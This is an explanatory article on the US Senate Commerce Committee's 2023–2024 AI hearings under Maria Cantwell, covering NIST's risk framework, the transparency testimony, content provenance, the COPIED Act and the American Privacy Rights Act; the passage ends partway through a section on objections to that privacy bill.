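# The US Senate Commerce Committee's AI hearings under Maria Cantwell, 2023–2024

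## The committee, its chair and the role of NIST

The US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Senate Commerce Committee) held three hearings devoted to artificial intelligence between September 2023 and November 2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following autumn several committees of Congress were asking what the federal government should do about such systems. The Commerce Committee treated AI mostly as a consumer and trade question. Its members wanted to know how people could tell AI-made material from the real thing, what companies could do with personal data, which technical standards American firms should follow, and whether new rules would help or hurt those firms against foreign rivals. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the committee throughout. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, was the ranking member,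 the senior member of the minority party.

The committee's jurisdiction explains much of this emphasis. Its subjects include standards, measurement and technology policy, and it has a standing duty to review science, communications and consumer affairs, according to Wikipedia's *United States Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*. It oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. It also oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has enforcement powers and can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices. The committee questions and votes on presidents' nominees to both agencies. Members backed Mark Meador for the FTC by 20 to 8, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Approves 14 Bills and Advances Two Nominations*.

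At a hearing, senators question invited witnesses in public and then send them further questions in writing. After the September 2023 hearing, senators had two weeks to submit written questions, and the witnesses had two more to answer. A hearing produces a printed record and perhaps some political pressure, but it does not change the law. The Commerce Committee amends and votes on bills at a markup, which it holds in what it calls an executive session. A bill approved there must still pass the full Senate and the House and be signed by the president.

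The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security held two of the three AI hearings. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired it, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was its ranking member. They had already worked together on AI in April 2023, when they wrote to leading technology associations to ask how the associations would use NIST's guidance, according to his office's *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Hickenlooper wanted Congress to set "reasonable rules of the road". Blackburn worried that doomsday talk would crowd out AI's benefits, and thought a national privacy law should come first.

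Cruz was much more hostile to regulation. His written statement appears in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee's transcript of the September 2023 hearing. In it, he argued that existing laws already applied to many uses of AI, that Congress knew too little to do more good than harm, and that it should "pause before we regulate". Cruz and Blackburn have held the two chairs since Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025.

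### Cantwell's AI record before 2023

Hickenlooper introduced Cantwell in September 2023 as having "probably more direct history with AI than any other senator". Some of that may have been courtesy, but her legislative record on AI does start early. On December 12, 2017, she introduced the FUTURE of AI Act with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. At that time no part of the federal government was responsible for AI, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's office in *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017). The bill would have had the Commerce Department set up an advisory committee, with 18 months to make recommendations on four subjects that Cantwell raised again six years later: workforce changes, individual privacy, unbiased AI, and a climate of innovation that kept American companies competitive.

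A Commerce subcommittee under Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, held a hearing on AI the same morning. In the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), Cantwell asked mainly about the government's own use of AI. She wanted AI to find errors in code before attackers did, and complained that a single employee's failure to install a patch had cost "everybody a lot of money". Other exchanges were closer to the later debate. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, thought the government should not buy AI systems whose workings it could not explain. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned against giving everyone a right to opt out of automated decisions, arguing that a lender could not run entirely on AI if every rejected applicant could demand a human appeal.

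The 2017 bill stalled in committee. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2020 with law enforcement added to the list of subjects, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in an executive session, according to the committee's announcement, *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee*. Congress then enacted much the same idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of a much larger defense act.

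The act created the National AI Advisory Committee. Under the U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the commerce secretary appoints its members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. They advise the president on thirteen subjects, the first of which is US competitiveness, and report to the president and Congress at least once every three years. Cantwell's bill had separate headings for privacy and bias, but the section names them only in the duties of a subcommittee on law enforcement. The main list covers "ethical, legal, safety, security" issues and individual rights in general terms. The consumer protection half of the original proposal therefore survived in somewhat less detail than the competitiveness half.

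The advisory committee can only make recommendations, and Cantwell found its pace frustrating. Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade group BSA, and Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in September 2023. Both were among the committee's 27 original members, whose appointment NIST announced. Cantwell reminded them that Congress had given the committee "a few years" to think. She asked whether it had settled how to handle deepfakes internationally, given that national security and consumer protection belong to different agencies. Espinel replied that "the short answer is no", and added that there were limits on what members could say in public. In July 2026, NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no scheduled meetings.

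### The AI Risk Management Framework

The 2020 act also directed NIST to write a guide to managing the risks of AI. The agency worked on it for 18 months and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations, by NIST's count, before releasing it on January 26, 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It lists reliability, security, transparency, privacy and fairness among the traits of a trustworthy system. Its working part consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

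For example, if a bank buys a model from a software company and uses it to decide which loan applications to approve, the software company is the developer because it built the model, and the bank is the deployer because it uses it.

- **Govern.** The bank decides who answers for the model, who may switch it off, what records staff must keep and how much risk it is willing to carry. This function covers every stage and every system; the other three can apply to one system at a time.
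- **Map.** Staff write down what the model is for, what data it learned from and whom it could hurt. Loan applicants never touch the software, yet they bear the cost of its mistakes. The bank also has to find out how the developer tested the model. NIST warns that developers may not be open about this, or may have measured risk in a way that does not suit the deployer's purpose.
- **Measure.** Say the bank finds that the model approves 60% of applicants from one neighborhood and 42% from another, although people in both repay their loans equally well. It compares that gap of 18 percentage points with the record of its human loan officers, because a model that replaces people needs a human baseline. It tests again once the model is running, since results in use can differ from results in the laboratory.
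- **Manage.** The bank ranks the problems it has found and acts on them. It might ask for the model to be retrained, send doubtful refusals to a loan officer, or drop the model altogether. Then it goes back to measuring.

The framework has no rule for whether an 18-point gap is acceptable, because NIST deliberately sets no level of tolerable risk. It expects organizations to follow existing law and the rules of their sector, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where neither settles the matter. The bank could work through all four functions conscientiously, keep the model as it is, and still be using the framework. Only a separate law, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, might stop it. NIST also acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure many of these risks, and that organizations can game or oversimplify the existing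 measures.

Companies like a guide of this kind, probably because they helped to write it, can adapt it to their size and business, and choose their own thresholds. It lets legislators act on AI without creating a new agency or voting on the thresholds. NIST can also revise it faster than Congress can amend a statute. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote to the subcommittee that government's role at this early stage should be to help developers move toward consensus best practices, and he praised NIST's framework as a crucial step.

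Voluntary guidance can also become a requirement, which gives senators who want more than guidance a reason to support it. NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework was voluntary for everyone until 2017, when it became mandatory for federal agencies. In 2023, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, tried to make the AI framework mandatory for agencies too, through an amendment to the annual defense bill.

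Until Congress requires private companies to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a firm that ignores it breaks no law. NIST cannot inspect the firm, fine it or make it publish its test results. The framework also gives an applicant turned down by a bank's model no right to an explanation. A central dispute among the September 2023 witnesses was whether Congress should turn parts of the framework into legal duties.

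The ease of revision also leaves the framework open to political changes. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's online *Executive Summary* of the framework describes a revised version as in progress. It is unclear how much of the guidance on harmful bias, the part that matters most to the loan applicants, will remain.

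### Cantwell's case in September 2023

Cantwell's loosely organized remarks at the first hearing returned to five themes. She said AI, like the internet before it, needed "an open and transparent system" for new ideas to thrive. She wanted ideas on how to "drive innovation and maintain U.S. leadership". She thought privacy and AI rules "go hand in hand" because strong privacy law prevents harmful misuse of information. She called for a "forceful bright line" against discrimination. She also wanted a training program "as grand as the GI Bill was after World War II", the 1944 law that paid for returning soldiers' education. She gave no cost or design for the program at the hearing.

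Cantwell's point about discrimination goes furthest beyond NIST's approach. She feared a digital form of redlining, the old practice of denying loans and services to whole neighborhoods, often because of the residents' race. A machine-learning system could learn such a pattern and apply it for years before anyone noticed. She had also concluded from the testimony on deepfakes that there was no "fail-safe" technical remedy, so she wanted a privacy law that banned discrimination and that people could invoke once they had suffered substantial harm. Under such a law, the bank in the example could no longer decide for itself how large a gap in approvals to accept.

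Cruz also used the comparison with the internet, but drew the opposite lesson from Cantwell. He argued that American internet companies came to lead the world because both parties chose in the 1990s to keep government out of the way. The early internet had both the open systems Cantwell was talking about and the light regulation Cruz favored, so the comparison doesn't show which of them was right.

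The argument that standards help competitiveness rests partly on trust. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said that AI needs trust to be widely accepted by society. Espinel told the subcommittee that businesses will adopt only the AI products they trust, so the countries best at encouraging responsible adoption will gain the most jobs and growth. Nobody at the hearing offered data showing that standards speed up adoption. Several senators pointed out that autocorrect, voice assistants and shopping recommendations had been around for years. Those products spread without any AI standard. The argument seems stronger for uses such as loan screening, where a buyer has to answer to regulators and courts for what the product does.

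The second step is that American companies can sell abroad without redesigning or retesting their products if other governments build their rules on a standard those companies helped to write. Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, said US and other Western companies were leading the work at the international standards bodies. He hoped the results would become the "bedrock" of the European Union's AI law, but conceded that the EU had not settled the matter. Espinel added that time for American influence was running out as other governments moved ahead with legislation.

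Trade groups have a real commercial interest in this idea, and one would expect them to argue for it, but Cantwell took it up too. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), the bill that the three senators sponsored in 2024 to authorize the AI Safety Institute also directed the government to seek an alliance of like-minded democracies on AI standards.

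### The hearings

The committee's three AI hearings under Cantwell were:

- September 12, 2023: "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence", before the consumer protection subcommittee.
- July 11, 2024: "The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant", before the full committee.
- November 19, 2024: "Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams", before the consumer protection subcommittee.

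AI also came up on October 4, 2023, when the full committee questioned Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the head of the National Science Foundation about the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor factories and research. In her opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHIPS and Science Implementation and Oversight* (2025), Cantwell said the country had to stay competitive in AI, 5G wireless and quantum computing. She called the shortage of skilled workers one of the biggest gaps the act had left, and said the semiconductor industry alone faced a shortfall of 67,000 people by 2030.

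## The September 2023 hearing on AI transparency

Hickenlooper wanted the hearing of September 12, 2023, to help Americans understand what AI can and cannot do, reduce its risks to consumers, and increase public trust in it through transparency. He thought NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was already a start. He told the subcommittee that the replies to the letter he and Blackburn had sent in April showed companies building "accountability, transparency, and fairness into their products".

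Senator Hickenlooper described his letter as one to tech companies, but the text his office published (2023) is addressed to six trade associations: BSA, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Roundtable and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. TechNet (2023) replied in May, ITI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) in June, and the Business Roundtable (2023) in July. These replies are weak evidence that the framework changed any product, since a trade association chooses what to report about its members.

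BSA and ITI also supplied two of the four witnesses, Victoria Espinel and Rob Strayer. The other two were Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon and Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people record trustworthy video of abuses. The Senate Commerce Committee's transcript includes the witnesses' testimony and later written answers.

### Five things called transparency

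The witnesses used the word "transparency" for at least five practices, and someone could favor some and oppose others. The earlier example of a bank that buys a loan-screening model from a software company illustrates this.

- Notice: the bank tells customers on its website that they are chatting with a machine.
- Content labels: an AI-made video carries a mark or record of its origin, so viewers can learn that the "bank president" in an online advertisement is synthetic.
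- Model cards: the software company publishes a fact sheet on the model's intended uses and limits.
- Training-data disclosure: the company documents where its old loan records came from, what right it had to use them and how it checked them for bias.
- Impact assessments: the companies review the harm the model could do and write down what they did about it.

Notice was the least controversial form of transparency. Espinel and Krishnan both thought people should know when they are talking to a chatbot. Strayer agreed in his written answers, at least for generative systems that could materially deceive or influence someone. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that a general rule would put the same warning on search engines, spellcheckers and voice assistants, and people would stop reading it. Her objection seems right for a rule covering every product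 with some AI in it, but weak against a rule limited to chatbots that people could mistake for humans.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) had a different worry, that a compulsory label could defeat the purpose for people who use AI because it writes like a person. This argument is more persuasive for an email that someone drafts with AI and sends under their own name than for a customer service line, where the customer has no other way of finding out that they are dealing with AI.

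The witnesses disagreed more about model cards and training data. Strayer cited model cards as proof that ITI's members were already being open. Krishnan replied in writing that the cards describe the data only at a high level and follow no standard template. He wanted Congress to require something like a nutrition label for training data, which outside auditors could verify as they do financial statements. He also wanted an independent test report before systems were deployed for high-stakes uses such as health care and hiring. Strayer warned against any rule that would force companies to reveal source code or sensitive intellectual property. A list of data sources need not include code, but some developers would probably call the list itself a trade secret.

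### Espinel's proposal and the bank loan

Espinel, speaking for the software lobby BSA, told the subcommittee that best-practice documents, including BSA's own, "are not enough", and that NIST's framework was not sufficient either. BSA had been asking for legislation since 2021. She wanted a law requiring companies to run risk management programs, carry out annual impact assessments for high-risk uses, and publicly certify that they had done both. She used "high-risk" to mean systems that determine eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to public places.

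She supported assessments because bias can enter a system where its users are unlikely to see it. She cited a widely used hospital algorithm that predicted patients' future needs from past spending on their care. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them. Because the algorithm treated spending as a measure of need, it gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were equally sick.

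Espinel insisted that the law give developers and deployers different duties because they know different things. Her example of a deployer was a bank making loan decisions. Suppose the developer of the model used by the bank with the 18-point gap in approvals between two neighborhoods had tested it on national data before selling it, and honestly reported a gap of only two points. The bank serves a neighborhood where many people have short credit histories, so the larger gap appears only once real applications come in. The bank can see the approvals, repayments and complaints, but it probably can't see that short credit histories were rare in the training data, and it may be unable to retrain the model. The developer knows about the data and can retrain the model, but it won't learn of the gap unless the bank shares its figures.

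Separate duties make sense because a duty on only one company would address only part of the problem, but the split also lets each company blame the other. Under Espinel's outline, a developer's assessment would cover the system's intended use, its known limitations, the known and likely high risks, the type of training data and the testing done before sale. A developer that tested very little would have few known limitations to report. Krishnan's outside auditor would be a check on that, but Espinel's proposal did not include one. Internal teams would do the assessments, partly because showing them to third parties could expose trade secrets and private data. An applicant who was turned down could learn that the bank had certified an assessment, but not what the assessment found.

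BSA represents companies that sell software to other businesses, among them Microsoft, Adobe, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday. Its proposal would put real obligations on them, but it would exempt everyday office software, would not require members to publish their assessments or admit auditors, and would leave customers with much of the responsibility for what happens after a sale. Espinel said many members already had extensive risk programs, so a legal requirement might cost them less than it would cost competitors without such programs. These advantages suggest why an industry group would volunteer for this kind of regulation, though they don't make the proposal a bad one.

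In his written questions, Cruz pressed Espinel on the cost of impact assessments. He compared them to the environmental reviews that federal law requires for major projects, which he said averaged more than 600 pages and four and a half years. Espinel answered that a law could limit assessments to a short list of questions, and that companies could reuse work they already had to do under state privacy laws. Cruz had asked for concrete evidence of the burden on large, medium and small businesses, but her reply contained no figures. When he asked which member companies supported annual assessments, she answered for BSA as a whole and referred him to its membership list.

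### Does existing law already cover it?

Todd Young, who worked with Cantwell on the 2017 bill, proposed testing any new rule by asking whether existing law already addressed the harm. After talking to experts, he had concluded that it did in the vast majority of cases, though not all.

Strayer took a similar position. ITI represents a broader range of companies than BSA, including hardware and semiconductor makers as well as software and internet firms. He wanted Congress to review existing law before writing more, and pointed to copyright law for training data, the Federal Trade Commission Act for deception, product liability for physical injury, and the Civil Rights Act for discrimination. He thought new legislation would make sense only where these proved insufficient. He also wanted new requirements to follow international standards, such as the AI management standard that a joint committee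 of two international standards bodies was then writing. He argued that regulators could not apply their rules effectively without agreed ways of measuring a model's risks.

Strayer was right that the measurement problem is real, and NIST says much the same. But reviews and standards can take years, and under his approach ITI's members would have no new duties in the meantime. He also wanted the deployer to be responsible for telling consumers about AI, which would relieve developers of that task. He warned that training costs, falling by an estimated 70% a year, would let developers leave countries with stifling rules. This argument is weaker for uses like lending, because a bank with American customers must obey American law wherever its software comes from.

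Young's test gives a mixed answer for the bank. The law already bans discrimination in lending, so in one sense the harm is covered. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision, and the bank may not have looked for a pattern either. Espinel made roughly this point when she told Cruz that assessments can help a company discover that its system may break an existing law. The test would be more useful if it covered whether anyone is likely to notice a harm, as well as whether the harm is illegal. Young thought agencies would need far more AI expertise to apply the laws they had.

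Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised the most practical objection to assessments. Developers update some systems weekly or even daily, so a formal review could be out of date before it is finished. He added that an algorithm is unlike an accounting ledger, "where the numbers either add up or don't", since nobody can calculate the correct amount of privacy or safety. He preferred to judge systems by their results. That would help where results are visible, as with the bank's approval rates, but someone still has to collect them. An annual assessment would miss a harmful update made the following week, but this is perhaps a better argument for continuous monitoring than for no assessment.

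Omaar argued that making a system's decisions explainable can reduce its accuracy, and that AI should not have to meet a higher standard than human decision-makers, who are not always transparent. She acknowledged that researchers had not systematically measured how often this trade-off occurs, and asked Congress to fund that work. Cruz went further, calling guardrails "pseudo-regulations disguised as safety measures" and the FTC's investigation of OpenAI a clear abuse of authority.

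### How watermarks and provenance records work

BSA's list of high-risk uses would not have covered the cases Cantwell opened with. A family in Pierce County, Washington, had received a call in which a scammer used AI to imitate their daughter's voice, said she had been in a car accident and demanded $10,000. A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly moved the stock market. The witnesses suggested content labels for such material.

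Gregory complained that people use "watermarking" for three different techniques. A visible mark, such as the words "Made with AI" on a picture, is easy to understand but easy to crop out. An invisible watermark makes small changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but matching software can detect. Google had released SynthID, an invisible watermark for images, two weeks before the hearing. The drawback is that each company's invisible watermark tends to need that company's detector.

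The third technique is a signed record of how someone made and edited a file. Adobe, Microsoft and others have developed a shared standard for these records through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a compatible camera or AI tool creates an image, it attaches a record of the image's origin, such as which AI generator produced it. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the fingerprint and the record with a secret cryptographic key. Compatible editing software adds its own signed entry, such as "background replaced". Anyone with a checking tool can later test the signatures, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record without signing the change.

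A screenshot or an upload can still strip the provenance record, and a missing record does not prove that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures have none. Gregory, who had helped lead C2PA's work on threats and harms, also cautioned that provenance does not show that content is true. A state television channel could sign every frame of a misleading report, while a citizen journalist with real footage might avoid the system out of fear.

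Krishnan wanted Congress to require every model that produces content, open or closed, to label its output and come with a tool that detects the label. Besides protecting consumers, this would help developers keep AI-made material out of their training data. He admitted that labeling text remained difficult and that some open-source models would never comply. In a written question, Hickenlooper mentioned a case in which changing one line of open-source code had removed an image watermark. Cruz asked how often the best tools wrongly flag authentic images as AI-made, and Krishnan answered with a list of papers but did not give an error rate.

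Labels work best when the people making the content aren't trying to deceive anyone. The Pierce County scammer would have been unlikely to add one, and an ordinary phone call has nowhere to display it. Krishnan's other proposal might help more in such cases. He wanted a national AI response team modeled on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the government set up after the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988. The new team would connect developers with users, catalog failures, test models and circulate fixes. Krishnan thought it could also track deepfakes across borders, even those whose makers ignored labeling standards.

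Gregory worried mainly that a labeling system could harm the people using it. He wanted it to record how someone made a piece of content, including any use of AI, but not who made it. Otherwise an authoritarian government could use it to trace a dissident, or an abuser to find a former partner. He said the law might require labels on some AI content, but provenance for ordinary photographs and video should always be voluntary. He also distrusted rules that apply only to listed high-risk uses, because the risk depends on who is exposed and companies would make many of the judgments. He asked instead for rules based on people's rights, with the affected groups consulted first. His objection is a useful corrective to the BSA list, although he said less than Espinel about what a company would have to do.

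### Cantwell's questions

Cantwell asked what the federal role on deepfakes should be, mentioning watermarks and a rapid warning system like the Amber Alerts for missing children. When she asked who should be in charge, the witnesses gave different answers. Gregory praised the FTC and wanted research support beyond DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Krishnan thought Congress should take the lead by requiring labels. Strayer suggested NIST because it had a record of producing standards that others accept. Nobody proposed a single agency to handle the whole problem, perhaps because it includes fraud, elections and sexual abuse.

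Gregory then said that his organization often saw people dismiss real recordings as AI fakes, and that local journalists without forensic tools could not prove them real. Cantwell called the subject "very near and dear to my heart" and quickly turned from forensic tools to newspaper revenue. She argued that large platforms had taken advertising revenue that belonged to newspapers such as *The Seattle Times*, and that AI would speed up the damage. She said, without giving a source, that news organizations accounted for about 25% of the traffic on big sites. She added that Congress would, if necessary, look again at fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

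Krishnan agreed that AI developers should disclose what journalism they use and pay for it. He added that chatbots and search engines might send newspapers readers they would not otherwise have. He wanted research on where the traffic goes, though Cantwell seemed to regard that question as settled.

### The COPIED Act

Cantwell addressed both of her concerns, deepfakes and payment for journalism, in a bill she announced on July 11, 2024, with Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Introduce Legislation to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* gives the bill's full name as the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act, or COPIED Act.

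The bill would have NIST develop guidelines and standards for provenance information, watermarking and the detection of synthetic content. It would also bar internet platforms, search engines and social media companies from interfering with provenance information, according to Piracy Monitor's *US Senate group intros bill to combat copyright violations in AI-generated deepfakes*. This would address one weakness of C2PA records, which is that platforms can strip them when a user uploads a picture.

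The third part is about property. Mintz's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce Bill to Address AI Deepfakes* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes a ban on using copyrighted content to train AI models without authorization. Owners could sue platforms that used their work without permission or tampered with its provenance data. Gregory had mentioned that a C2PA record can show whether the creator allows AI training, and the bill would give that kind of statement legal force. The bill is in slight tension with his rule about recording how content was made and not who made it, because an owner who wants to sue has to be identifiable, but voluntary identification would resolve this.

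The supporters named in the committee's announcement come mostly from news, music and acting, including the News/Media Alliance, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Nashville Songwriters. In statements collected by Senator Cantwell's office, the Recording Industry Association of America called provenance a "fundamental building block" for enforcing creators' rights. Ripon Advance's *Blackburn cosponsors bipartisan bill to stifle use of deepfakes* quoted Blackburn as arguing that deepfakes let people profit from counterfeits of artists. Named opponents are much harder to find than supporters. The training ban conflicts with Strayer's testimony, which left such questions to existing copyright law, but that doesn't show that ITI opposed the bill.

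Mintz thought the bill was unlikely to pass in that Congress, and it did not. The Senate Commerce Committee announced that the same three senators have since reintroduced it. According to an undated update to BABL AI's *U.S. Senator Introduces COPIED Act to Combat AI Deepfakes*, the bill had not yet passed Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it again.

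Provenance labels have spread since the hearing. In 2023, Gregory could not point to a widely used common standard. OpenAI and Google have since attached C2PA records to images from their generators, and some cameras and phones sign photographs as they take them. Coverage is still incomplete, and many files lose their records when people share them. Legal requirements have come mainly from outside Congress. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act, which state legislators scheduled to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden provenance data and offer the public a free tool to detect it. This is close to what Krishnan asked for.

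## The July 2024 hearing on AI and privacy

Cantwell held the full committee's hearing on July 11, 2024, while her main privacy bill was failing in the House. She had written the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and they released a draft in April. McMorris Rodgers scheduled a markup for June 27, but a staff member announced minutes before the start that it was canceled. Axios' *House Energy and Commerce cancels markup* (2024) called the bill "all but dead". On July 10, Cantwell told Axios that she didn't think the bill was finished in the House, and that people needed to understand how AI was accelerating the use of their data.

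Cantwell's opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), compared adding AI to existing surveillance with "putting fuel on a campfire in the middle of a windstorm". She cited a Seattle man whose car insurance rose 21% because his Chevrolet was sending his driving data to brokers, who passed it to his insurer. She also cited a suicide crisis line that shared conversations with a for-profit affiliate, which used them to train an AI product. The insurance case did not require AI, but Cantwell argued that AI gives companies a reason to collect more of this data and makes it easier to draw conclusions from it.

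She also raised voice-cloning scams and a Russian network of fake social media accounts, which fit the argument less well. A bot can post propaganda without knowing anything about its readers. When she asked what regulators could do about bots, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that it was hard and that Russian propagandists would not comply with American law. He thought that a privacy law might help but that the problem was broader.

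### What APRA would have done

APRA's basic rule was data minimization. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), a company could collect, use, keep or transfer personal data only if this was necessary and proportionate to provide something the customer had asked for, or if it served one of fifteen listed purposes, such as market research. Companies would need consent to transfer sensitive data, including health, financial and precise location information.

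The April draft would also have banned uses of personal data that discriminate against protected groups and let people opt out of certain algorithmic decisions. Companies with more than $250 million in annual revenue and large amounts of data would have had to assess the effects of their algorithms.

The hardest bargaining was over lawsuits and state laws. APRA included a private right of action, which would let individuals, not only government agencies, sue over some violations. In return, it would preempt (displace) state privacy laws, with exceptions for subjects such as health records and employee privacy. Preemption was a real concession by Cantwell, whose earlier Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act would have left state laws alone unless they directly conflicted with it. A House bill with a similar compromise, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, had passed the same House committee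 53 to 2 in July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

By the time of the hearing there were two quite different versions of APRA, the April draft and the June 2024 text that the House committee had been about to consider. The June text had dropped both the civil rights section and the right to opt out of algorithmic decisions, according to *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, nevertheless credited the "latest text" with the opt-out. Cruz attacked the bill for regulating algorithms "under the guise of civil rights". Both descriptions fit the April draft better than the June text.

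### From a shopping basket to a price

In his written statement, *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Calo (2024) described three ways AI makes privacy problems worse. First, developers need enormous amounts of data, so companies have a reason to scrape public data and keep what they already hold. Second, AI can infer intimate facts from ordinary ones. Third, it widens the gap between what a company knows about its customers and what they know about the company, which makes customers easier to exploit.

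In a hypothetical example, a store keeps two years of a customer's purchases under her loyalty card number, partly to train a model. She switches to unscented lotion and starts buying vitamin supplements. Neither purchase is very private, but the combination often means a pregnancy, and the model estimates an 80% chance of one based on other customers' purchases. It also estimates that the most she would pay for a stroller, which economists call her reservation price, is $330. The store's app shows her that price, though other customers can buy the stroller for $300. She doesn't know that the store has made either estimate.

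Minimization would limit the data the store keeps in the first place. The store needs a record of each purchase to take payment and handle returns, but probably not two years of purchases under her name. Without that history, the model would be much less likely to detect a change. APRA's list of permitted purposes is one weakness, because a retailer could argue that studying shopping patterns is market research. It would have more trouble arguing that setting one customer's price is market research.

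A rule on sensitive inferences would apply when the model labels her as pregnant. Calo wanted the law to treat an inferred pregnancy the same way as one she had reported herself. APRA's definition of sensitive data arguably covered this already, since it included health information, but its general consent rule for such data applied to transfers. A store that made the inference itself and used it only in its own app might not have needed her consent, though minimization would still have applied. Neither rule bans charging people different prices, so the store could still charge more to everyone who shops late at night.

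None of the examples that Calo and Cantwell cited shows a company inferring a sensitive fact about someone and then raising that person's price because of it, though there is better evidence for each step separately. Calo cited reports that Target had identified pregnant customers from their shopping in 2012, and a study that predicted postpartum depression from Twitter activity with 83% accuracy. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret by itself, because if 15 in 100 new mothers had depression, a program that never diagnosed anyone would be right 85% of the time. He also said that Uber had studied whether people with a low phone battery would accept higher fares, but that does not show that Uber charged them more. In a written question, Cantwell cited research by Mozilla and Consumers International that found US prices from $4.99 to $26.99 for the same Tinder service, with older users tending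 to pay more. That is good evidence of personalized pricing, but a dating app doesn't have to infer its users' ages.

### Privacy law as AI law

Kak, who had advised the FTC on AI, told the committee that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation". She thought the idea that AI needs an entirely new legal framework mostly helps large companies, because it delays rules and gives those companies time to influence them. Privacy law already covers the data that goes into a model, the purposes for which a company may reuse it, and what happens to the people the data describes.

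Kak's main example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that would take continuous screenshots of a person's computer activity. Under a minimization rule, Microsoft would have had to document why the feature's usefulness justified creating an attractive target for hackers. Kak thought the company would probably never have announced it. That is a guess, and a company can write a persuasive justification for almost anything. Brazil is a stronger example because a privacy law there had stopped an AI project. The country's data protection regulator had recently barred Meta from training AI on its users' data after finding images of children in training data.

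Kak also wanted independent outsiders to assess AI systems, and said companies should not "grade their own homework". This went further than the internal assessments that BSA's Victoria Espinel had proposed in 2023. When Hickenlooper asked how often AI models expose personal data unnecessarily, Kak said nobody knew, because companies don't have to disclose it. Hickenlooper noted that his subcommittee's hearings had already covered these issues extensively.

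Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that consent alone doesn't work because people can't foresee everything a company might do with their data. He said the law must forbid some uses even if the customer has clicked "agree", but he still wanted companies to ask permission before training AI on personal data. Calo made a similar point by noting that shoppers can choose how much fat is in their milk, but not how much arsenic.

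Tiwari also called privacy "a competitive differentiator" and said that about 140 countries have national privacy laws. Mozilla has an obvious interest in this argument, since it advertises Firefox as the private choice. The argument is also in some tension with his warning of a "race to the bottom" in which companies compete by exploiting data. If privacy reliably won customers, there would be no such race. Both claims could be true if people value privacy but can't tell which companies provide it, in which case a common legal standard would help. His technical examples were more convincing. Firefox translates web pages on the user's own device, so neither Mozilla nor anyone else receives the text, which shows that a company can collect less data without offering less.

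### Reed's case against APRA

Morgan Reed represented ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small and medium-sized app developers. He wanted a federal privacy law but did not support APRA. His most original objection was to its exemption for small businesses. APRA would displace state laws "covered by" its provisions, but state laws might still apply to the small firms it exempted. In that case, a bicycle shop in Nevada with customers from five other states would have to check each state's rules before emailing them about a tire sale, while Amazon followed one national standard.

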